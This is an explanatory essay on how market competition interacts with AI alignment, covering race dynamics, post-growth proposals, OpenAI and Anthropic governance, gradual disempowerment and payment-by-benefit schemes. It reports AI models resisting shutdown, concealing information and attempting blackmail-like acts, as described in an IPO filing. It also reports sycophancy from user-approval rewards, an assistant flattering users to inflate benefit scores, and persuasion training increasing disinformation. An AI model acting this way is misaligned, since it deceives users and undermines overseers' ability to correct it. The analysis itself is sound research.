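# AI alignment and the alignment of the economic system: how market incentives speed up AI development and adoption

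## What the two alignment problems are and how they meet

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, without unintended harm. Economic alignment is the similar problem of setting up an economy so that its rewards lead firms to do what is good for people. The two problems meet in the few companies that train the most capable AI models. These developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do much of the research on AI alignment. They also compete for customers and investors, and a developer that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose both to a rival that does not.

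Researchers, executives and campaigners disagree about whether anyone can solve the first problem without also working on the second. They disagree partly because "aligned" can mean aligned with the wishes of very different people.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) observes that many definitions of AI alignment refer to "our" goals without specifying who "we" are. It distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

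Direct alignment is already difficult. The operator has to work out what she wants and convey it in a form the system can use, and the system has to turn that goal into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a programmer who wants a résumé filter free of racial bias and therefore leaves race out of the training data. The filter relies on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased.

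Their example of a social failure is a recommendation model that a social network's operator builds to maximise user engagement. The operator learns that the model sharply increases political polarisation, and he changes nothing. The model is directly aligned because it does what he asked, but it harms everyone who has to live with the polarisation. In a variant, the operator is dismayed to learn of this effect. The model and its effects are the same, but the case is now also a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the model a narrower goal than the one he had. Observing the system's behaviour is therefore not enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

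Social alignment is also difficult because people within a society disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no rule short of dictatorship can always combine people's individual rankings into one consistent social ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system violates social alignment when it makes choices that society generally agrees it should not make. The standard does not apply where there is no such agreement. There is clear agreement on avoiding human extinction, but not on many questions about how companies should use AI.

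Until recently, they write, societies relied entirely on "social alignment by extension", in which law and custom bind the operator and the operator controls the system. This works only if the operator respects the norms and the system does what the operator intends. Economic alignment affects the first condition, because the operator is usually a company and a company's conduct depends heavily on what earns it money. Progress on direct alignment does not fix a failure of that first condition, and if anything makes it worse, because the system then does more exactly what a badly motivated company wants.

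### How far a firm resembles a trained model

Korinek and Balwit call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so a profit-seeking business and an AI system both qualify. Similar processes also shape their behaviour. Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Markets act on firms in a comparable way, because profitable firms attract capital and grow while the others shrink.

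In both alignment problems, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Profit is often a decent proxy because customers tend to pay for things they value, but it omits whatever nobody pays for. The engagement model is rewarded for clicks, which are a proxy for advertising revenue, which is itself a proxy for value to users. Neither clicks nor revenue accounts for polarisation.

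The likeness is limited, though, because a firm consists of people who bring their own motives to work. Korinek and Balwit point out that employees, customers and shareholders press companies to give up practices they consider unethical, and that norms among AI researchers constrain what AI companies build. A firm is also subject to law, which can forbid or tax conduct that the market rewards. Korinek and Balwit regard law as indispensable because informal norms affect a corporation only indirectly, through the people in it.

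Finally, a court can dissolve a company, and bankruptcy can end one. A developer can also withdraw or retrain a model, but the company that earns money from the model usually makes that decision. The comparison explains well enough why a measured reward can drift away from what people wanted, but it is less useful for choosing remedies. Legislatures can deal with firms in ways that have no close counterpart in model training, and developers can change a model's dispositions far more directly than shareholders can change a manager's.

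### Externalities and the choice between careful and fast

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. Korinek and Balwit's AI examples include surveillance that intrudes on privacy and automation that lowers wages. Externalities can also be good. A tool for scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than its maker earns from it. Korinek and Balwit want decisions to take these effects into account, not necessarily to eliminate them. They also accept that competition hurts the loser. When one developer takes customers from another, society tolerates the damage as long as consumers benefit and both companies obey the law.

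Competition becomes a safety problem when the way to win also creates risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 12 units, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each gets 6 units. If only one goes fast, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Going fast also raises the chance of a serious accident. Each developer that goes fast causes an expected loss of 3 units to itself and 3 to its rival, perhaps because an accident at one company frightens customers away from both.

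| Invented payoffs (A's first, B's second) | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A is fast** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 7 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by being fast. Either way, A does better by 1 unit if it goes fast, because speed wins it 4 more units of the market and adds only 3 to its expected losses from accidents. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 0, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful and each gets 6.

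Game theorists call a table like this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest collective-action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off. Racing here means developing faster than the developers would jointly choose because each fears losing to a rival. Restraint by one company does not solve the problem, because if A alone turns careful, its result falls from 0 to −1. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, can solve it. In this example, charging any developer that goes fast 2 units would make care the better choice for both.

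The table also leaves out losses to the public. If each developer that goes fast imposes a further expected loss of 5 units on outsiders, neither company counts that loss. Cooperation between the developers would not necessarily protect outsiders, because with somewhat different numbers the two might agree to go fast.

How well this applies to real companies depends on the ordering of the payoffs. If an accident reduced the fast developer's payoff by 5 units instead of 3, care would be the better choice even without a rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Formal race models, such as those in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), show when racing is the better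 strategy.

### The mismatch between company incentives and risk reduction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats both the externality and the race as market failures. The report synthesises existing research, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and recommends no specific policies. According to the report, market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between company incentives and the level of risk reduction that is best for society. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many potential AI harms fall on third parties. The report gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not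 included in the cost of developing the product.

They add that competition makes the trade-off harder. A firm that invests heavily in reducing risk, or delays a release for more testing, may fall behind less cautious rivals and lose market share. They see similar pressure on governments, which increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important and may hesitate to impose safety measures that other countries don't.

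The same account contains some evidence on the other side. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether the voluntary measures work over the long term. They also note that developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, including what safety problems arose during development. This may limit the market's ability to correct itself, since customers can reward only the safety they can observe.

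Their discussion describes mechanisms but gives no estimate of the shortfall in safety spending. It seems to be good support for the claim that incentives and safety can diverge, but weak support for any claim about how far they have diverged.

### What incentives can speed up

"Speed" can refer to research, release or adoption, and different people control each. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, distinguishes the three by defining competitive dynamics as rivals rapidly "developing, deploying, and applying" AI to gain an advantage.

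Research consists of the experiments, training runs and internal testing that a developer does before anyone outside can use the result. Hurrying gives the developer a lead over rivals later. Outsiders see little of this work, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Release is the decision to make a model available, and a developer that delays it can lose sales almost immediately.

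Adoption means that other firms and the public start using AI. A bank or hospital decides for itself when to adopt, with its own competitors in mind, although developers can speed up the decision by cutting prices. Bengio and colleagues say that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week as of February 2026, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

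Slowing one of these activities does not necessarily slow the others. A developer that postpones a release can keep training its next model, and one that stopped training altogether could still sell its existing models to more customers. But the activities are connected, because revenue from adoption can pay for more research.

### The size of the commercial prize

The amounts at stake are very large, and the published figures vary in quality. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Such interim figures are normally unaudited. The company's annualised run rate, a projection that extends recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion on 31 October, according to filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar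 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of its November stock-market listing.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, and most of its financial figures reach the press through anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites one such source for revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays another source's figure of a $10.9 billion operating loss for the same quarter. The financial reward is still mostly an expectation of future profit.

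*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also cites unnamed people for its figure of $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November. It reports that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing and has committed to buy around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Commitments on that scale give a company a strong reason to keep sales growing.

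Annualised revenue figures call for particular caution. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), OpenAI told investors that same month that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic are also imprecise, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

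Even allowing for large errors, sums like these matter to the choice between careful and fast development. In the invented example, if the market doubled to 24 units and the shares stayed the same, a developer's gain from being the only one to go fast would rise from 4 units to 8, while its expected loss from an accident would stay at 3.

### Four positions

People who accept much of this description still draw different conclusions about what to do:

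- Some would change the economy first, on the ground that firms which depend on profit and growth will keep building AI to serve those ends, whatever safety researchers discover.
- Others would align AI systems and institutions together, because each shapes the other and a repair to one alone may not last.
- Defenders of the market would leave the pace to competing firms and their customers, a view that gets partial support from a model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which competition generally pushes the firms that build on an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the model's provider may invest too little.
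- Advocates of pacing, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, would keep the present economy and deliberately slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

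## The case for changing the economy first

The most developed argument for starting with the economy comes from post-growth economics, a school that would replace GDP growth as a goal with human wellbeing inside environmental limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply the school's ideas to AI. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

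1. AI systems take on the aims of the economic system that produces them.
2. The present economic system aims at endless growth, which differs from human wellbeing and a stable environment.
3. AI systems built within it are therefore unlikely to serve those ends, and anyone who wants to align AI has to align the economy first.

They write that if developers build highly capable AI in an economy devoted to growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". In their worst case, a system far more capable than people treats humanity as a resource for its own expansion.

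They support the premise about growth with three points from their field. Economic activity depends heavily on energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth rates in rich countries have been falling for some time. Economists dispute these points, but the argument about AI depends only on the claim that firms gain from expanding in ways that harm people outside them.

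Their forerunner is Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, a thought experiment about AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Pueyo assumes that engineers have already solved the technical problem of giving such systems the goals they intend, and asks what would follow in an economy with almost no political limits on markets. The answer depends on the earnings a firm keeps in order to expand. Across all firms, these are:

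retained earnings = output − wages − dividends and interest paid to households − depreciation − taxes

Firms that retain more of their income grow faster and displace the others, so competition favours the firms that pay people least. Wages fall towards the minimum needed to keep workers alive and working, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners are also a cost, so a firm without owners could outgrow one that pays dividends. In the end firms mostly buy from one another, and production serves no human purpose. Selection among firms is enough to cause this, even if nobody programs a machine to pursue growth. Pueyo stresses how uncertain all this is. The scenario assumes away nearly every political and technical obstacle, so it is more useful as a description of a mechanism than as a forecast.

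### Whether a model acquires its maker's aims

The weakest premise seems to be that AI systems "take on" the aims of the economy. This could mean that training gives a model growth as a goal of its own, or that a profit-seeking firm decides what to build, how long to test it and when to sell it, while the model itself does not have that goal.

O'Neill and colleagues assert that training would instil the goal, but they present no evidence about what goals trained models pursue. They estimate doubling times for 12 indicators of AI progress and investment, including the computing power used to train leading models, which doubled about every five months between 2010 and 2024. They also sketch five paths for world GDP per person and compare job satisfaction with exposure to automation across 417 occupations.

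They also draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Several AI scientists also blame misalignment on training systems to maximise a reward. But these are arguments against maximising in general. A workers' cooperative that trained a model in the same way would run the same risk, and a profit-seeking company could in principle train a model to stop once it had achieved enough.

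The social network's recommendation model, described earlier, is a better example for their side because the operator used its commercial measure as the training reward. But the model learned to pursue clicks, which is different from pursuing the company's growth, let alone the economy's. The connection to growth is weaker still for a model rewarded for writing code that passes tests.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including attempts to resist shutdown, conceal information and do something resembling blackmail. These behaviours do not suggest a drive for growth either. Anthropic does not want them, so they are failures of direct alignment, and a change of owner alone seems unlikely to fix them.

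There is much better evidence that commercial incentives affect firms' decisions. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic ties its revenue to new models and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has also said that, in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. That self-reported figure covers only one week and does not show how much computing power a developer without investors would devote to safety.

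So the evidence supports the claim about firms' choices but doesn't prove the claim about models' goals. This bears on whether the economy has to change first. If the economy affects AI mainly through company decisions, then anything that changes those decisions could help, including rules that don't require giving up growth as a national goal. And a model that resists shutdown would need technical work under any economic system.

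Changing the economy first may also take too long. O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to advance very quickly, and they cite the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 to 2032 between 2020 and April 2026. In November 2026, the research non-profit METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If progress is this fast, a programme that must remake the economy before anyone can align AI has very few years to do it. Pueyo gave a similar warning, that the economic changes have to come before a point of no return, which could arrive well before superhuman AI.

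### Proposals that would change what firms gain from speed

Several of the post-growth proposals do not depend on the doubtful claim about models' goals. (O'Neill and colleagues also propose a job guarantee and other measures on work and meaning, which have less to do with how fast developers move.)

O'Neill and colleagues' central idea is satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single objective to the extreme. Their framework is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health and employment, and whose outer ring marks the limits of the natural environment. A society does well if it is between the rings on every count. They illustrate this with a hypothetical path on which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and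 equality, and eases nutrient pollution but adds to climate change. A GDP maximiser could approve this path after adding up the gains and losses, but a satisficer could not, because better health does not make up for a shortfall in employment.

Suppose the two developers in the earlier example, who each choose to be careful or fast, are satisficers. Each needs only to break even, and is careful whenever being careful achieves that. If both are careful, each earns 6 units. Either could earn 7 by going fast, but neither needs to, so both can stay careful without any outside rule. But if one goes fast, the other loses 1 unit by being careful and has to go fast to break even. A satisficer that faces a profit-maximiser therefore ends up going fast as well. In this example, satisficing prevents the race only if every developer adopts it and trusts the others to keep to it.

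Caps require less trust because they would work even on firms that still wanted to grow, so they could be adopted separately from the rest of the programme. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limiting the energy that data centres use, or setting "compute budgets" that limit computing power, with taxes on environmental damage as an alternative. Their reason is environmental. People tend to use more of a process when it becomes more efficient, so efficiency alone may not reduce total consumption, whereas a cap limits the total directly. A binding limit on computing power would probably slow racing too, since O'Neill and colleagues regard growth in computing power as a key driver of recent progress.

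They would also govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage jointly. They borrow the idea of polycentric governance from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which many bodies at different levels share authority instead of leaving every decision to one central body or the market. Rules would cover data, energy and computing power. The proposal suits AI risks in that they cross borders, but it does not explain how the members of a commons would restrain a country or company that refused to join.

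O'Neill and colleagues would prefer firms to build "tool AI", meaning specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They favour tools over agentic systems, which make decisions and act on someone's behalf, because tools leave people in control. They also endorse a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it.

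Commercial pressure currently favors more autonomous AI over tools. Anthropic relies on its own models to help build their successors, and David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. If tools are safer, competition is selecting against the safer design in this case.

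Finally, O'Neill and colleagues would change who owns the developers. They suggest converting the main ones into non-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership, nationalising AI development, or placing it in an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Non-profits could still race one another for staff, chips and prestige. Nationalisation could end the race within a country but not the one between countries. A single international institution would have no rival as long as nobody developed AI outside it.

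### OpenAI's move away from non-profit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, but capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. The board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure so that the company could build powerful AI while insulated from bad market incentives.

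In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to TIME, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and used it. But the company depended on investors' money and employees' labour, and no charter could make either group stay. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the board said it had lost confidence in him and did not cite a dispute over delaying a particular model. It shows that investors and employees could overrule the board, but not how a non-profit board would have behaved if they had accepted its decision.

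In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a minority stake and the right to appoint directors. NPR reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing, though Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing.

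This history raises doubts about both Pueyo's prediction and the ownership remedy. Pueyo expected ownerless firms to do well because they could keep all their earnings. But AI developers have so far grown mainly on outside investment, and investors who supply tens of billions of dollars generally want a return and some influence.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they gave their company a different structure. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

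The Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NPR reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. It cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it exerts influence through the directors it chooses. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

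Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR. Its value reached $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Public investors have little control over the company and could not outvote the founders even if all of them wanted a faster release.

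However, all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over holding back a model for extra tests, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust's control. Both groups would have money at stake. Each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in total. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but the company still needs revenue.

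That need comes from competition, and Anthropic's structure offers little protection against it. Even if a trust stops shareholders from removing a cautious director, customers can still move to a better model. According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to spend at least $417 billion renting chips and servers, which it owes whatever happens to its business. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, or about six at the faster pace of the third quarter. A company with bills this large, and with most of its revenue coming from recent models, would find a long pause expensive under any charter. Anthropic could probably afford a delay of some months, since according to thezvi it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing added more.

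Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. In April 2026 the company restricted access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped them delay Mythos, but that they did so when "they felt they were leading the pack".

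Earlier, in February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. Under the new policy, according to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. The first of these conditions depends on how Anthropic compares with its rivals. When the policy changed, the trust already existed and Anthropic had no public shareholders to satisfy.

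When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure. Thezvi reads the prospectus as less firm, saying that Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has not been public long enough to tell whether the promise or the prospectus better predicts what it will do.

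### Whether one unusual company is a fair test

Defenders of the post-growth programme can reply that neither case tests their remedy. O'Neill and colleagues propose converting the main developers as a group, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each tried an unusual charter while competing with conventional companies for the same staff, chips and customers. Such competition would be expected to speed them up, because in the satisficing example even a developer content to break even has to hurry once its rival does. Both companies also depended on private investors, and neither was collectively owned in the sense O'Neill and colleagues intend.

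This seems right, so the two histories cannot refute the proposal, though they do show that changing one developer's legal form is not enough. However, there is little positive evidence for the proposal. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that non-profit and democratically run companies are more likely to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems, but that research is about business in general, and none of the companies was racing to build advanced AI.

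Pueyo's thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that ownership is the right thing to change, because a non-profit in it can pursue growth as hard as any other firm. Pueyo would instead change what competition rewards. One way to do this is a "common good balance sheet", an audited record of a firm's social and environmental performance that customers, lenders and governments would use to decide which firms to deal with. The record could include a measure of how dangerous a firm's software is. A system like this would put pressure on every developer, whoever owned it.

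The reply also makes the remedy much harder to carry out. If conversion works only when every serious developer converts, governments have to get all of them to convert, including those in rival countries. Governments that could do that could probably also limit how fast developers train new models, without first changing who owns them. Conversion might still help such a limit last, because owners with less to gain from speed would have less reason to lobby against it.

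## The case for aligning AI and institutions together

In the post-growth argument, the economy shapes AI. Other researchers think each shapes the other. Companies and governments decide what AI systems are for, but they depend less on people once those systems do much of the work. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether to align AI or institutions first. An obedient AI system will serve a badly aligned company's aims, and a well-aligned institution may not stay that way once AI has replaced the people who kept it aligned.

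### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how that drift could happen. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, to mean how well a system gives people what they want. They consider modern economies, states and cultures fairly well aligned in this sense, and ask what keeps them that way.

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that institutions need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A company that sells coffee has to please customers who have money, and most of them have it because another employer needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has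 given even autocrats a reason to educate their people and avoid provoking them too far.

AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and workers would matter less as customers. A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

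A firm or government could choose to keep people in charge, but doing so would put it at a disadvantage. A firm that requires human approval for every important decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Developers can copy an AI system and run it day and night, and firms that use it avoid the minimum wages and social security contributions they would owe for human staff. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect automation to make worthless, which makes automation more necessary. Governments face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. This resembles Pueyo's account of selection among firms, applied to states.

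Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to keep and spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with those followers. If AI systems come to write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without that limit.

Influence gained in one area also helps in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that protect their jobs, and to advertise until replacement seems normal. Weaker rules then bring it more profit. Kulveit and colleagues give the precedent of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes.

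This could happen even if direct alignment were perfect, with each AI system doing exactly what its operator asked, and managers, officials and consumers made individually sensible choices. In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

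The argument is a chain of conditional steps and depends heavily on AI replacing human labour almost completely. If people keep some work that machines cannot do as well, they keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not quantify it, and their figure for labour's share of GDP shows no decline so far. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Counting the firms that have adopted AI is a poor substitute, because people can still run a firm that uses AI heavily.

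### Paying AI providers for the benefit they bring

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions shape what AI systems optimize for. A social network measures a person's wish for meaningful connection by engagement, then by daily active users, then by quarterly revenue, and each proxy leaves out part of what the person wanted. A better recommendation system would not be enough, since investors would still judge the company by its revenue. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

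Edelman and colleagues think part of the problem lies in how economists and developers represent values. A record of choices does not show whether someone enjoys two hours of scrolling or can't stop. A written principle such as "be helpful" does not settle whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They favour "thick models of value", which also represent why people care about something and how their values fit together.

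One method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, then asks them which values it would be wiser to follow in each. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is an encouraging sign that people would accept the method, but it doesn't show that an AI system built on the results would make anyone better off.

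Their main economic proposal is a market intermediary, an AI agent that would negotiate for thousands of users at once, independently measure how much they benefit, and pay the AI provider accordingly. The idea comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*. On her own, a customer paying $20 has no power to negotiate with a company like Google, and she usually knows less than the company about how its product affects her.

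The intermediary would first interview users about what they want from an assistant and group those with similar needs. Providers would then bid for each group, naming a floor and a ceiling price, and a confident provider could accept a lower floor in return for a higher ceiling. After assigning the groups, the intermediary would keep checking how users were doing and set the payment within that range. It would also arrange finance or insurance for providers waiting to be paid.

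An invented example shows the intended effect. A provider can offer 10,000 people one of two assistants that cost the same to run. The engaging one encourages long conversations, and 9,000 people renew each month. The helpful one gets people through their tasks faster, and 8,000 renew. Under a flat fee of $20, the engaging assistant earns more. Now an intermediary instead pays $10 for each person who renews, plus $2 for every point of benefit on a scale from 0 to 10. The engaging assistant's true score is 3, and the helpful one's is 7.

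| Invented monthly revenue | Engaging assistant | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $180,000 | $160,000 |
| Payment by true benefit (scores of 3 and 7) | $144,000 | $192,000 |
| Payment by reported benefit (scores of 6 and 7) | $198,000 | $192,000 |

Payment by true benefit makes the helpful assistant more profitable than the engaging one. But an intermediary can observe only reported or estimated benefit. In the last row, the engaging assistant flatters its users into reporting a score of 6 instead of 3, which makes it the more profitable assistant again.

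Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure benefit, including how to resist manipulation and how to share the risk when results take years to appear. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that providers might bribe customers for good reviews. A reader added in a comment on its post that a gym cannot control whether its members turn up and train properly. Payment by results works today for aircraft maintenance and cloud computing, where both sides can cheaply check whether the plane can fly or the service is running. The institute expects AI to make vaguer outcomes measurable too, and proposes that audited non-profits compete to do the measuring.

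There is little evidence yet on whether it would work. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a trial in the summer of 2025 that would match 200 people with social events and outings, and in August it was recruiting testers for the app. A successful trial would be a modest first step towards contracts with AI developers.

Even with perfect measurement, the intermediary would pay only for benefits to its own users. The institute suggests covering related people in one contract, which could include friends or neighbours. The contract would not cover the general public, so the two developers choosing between careful and fast development could still race and impose the risk of an accident on everyone else.

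### How market feedback enters a model's training

Developers already use customers' approval to shape their models, so the problem of flattery is not confined to future contracts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's responses during training with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

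In this way, the market can influence the model itself as well as company decisions. A model could learn behaviors that customers reward but nobody intended to teach it. This does not support the claim, discussed earlier, that a model would acquire economic growth as a goal.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another AI model, playing 20 people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for its choices. They used 1,024 items per task for training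 and 1,024 more for testing.

Training usually made the models more persuasive. In direct contests with their untrained versions, the models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% (Qwen in sales) and 57.5% (Qwen on social media) of the time. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, and these people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

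El and Zou used a further AI model to look for harmful content. These are the shares of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Type of content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
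| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The rate rose in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another said a bombing had killed 80 people, though the reported death toll was 78.

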